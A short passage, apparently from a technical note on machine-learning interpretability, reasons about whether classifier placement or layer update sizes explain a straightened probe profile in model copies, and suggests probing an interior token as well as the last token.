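If the profile straightened only in the copy with a classifier, the classifier's position would be the likely cause. If it also straightened in the copy that writes the label, but not when all layers took equal steps, the size of the updates would be the more likely cause. The probes on that copy should be applied to a token inside the text as well as the last token, because just before the answer the late layers may already contain the word the model is about to write.
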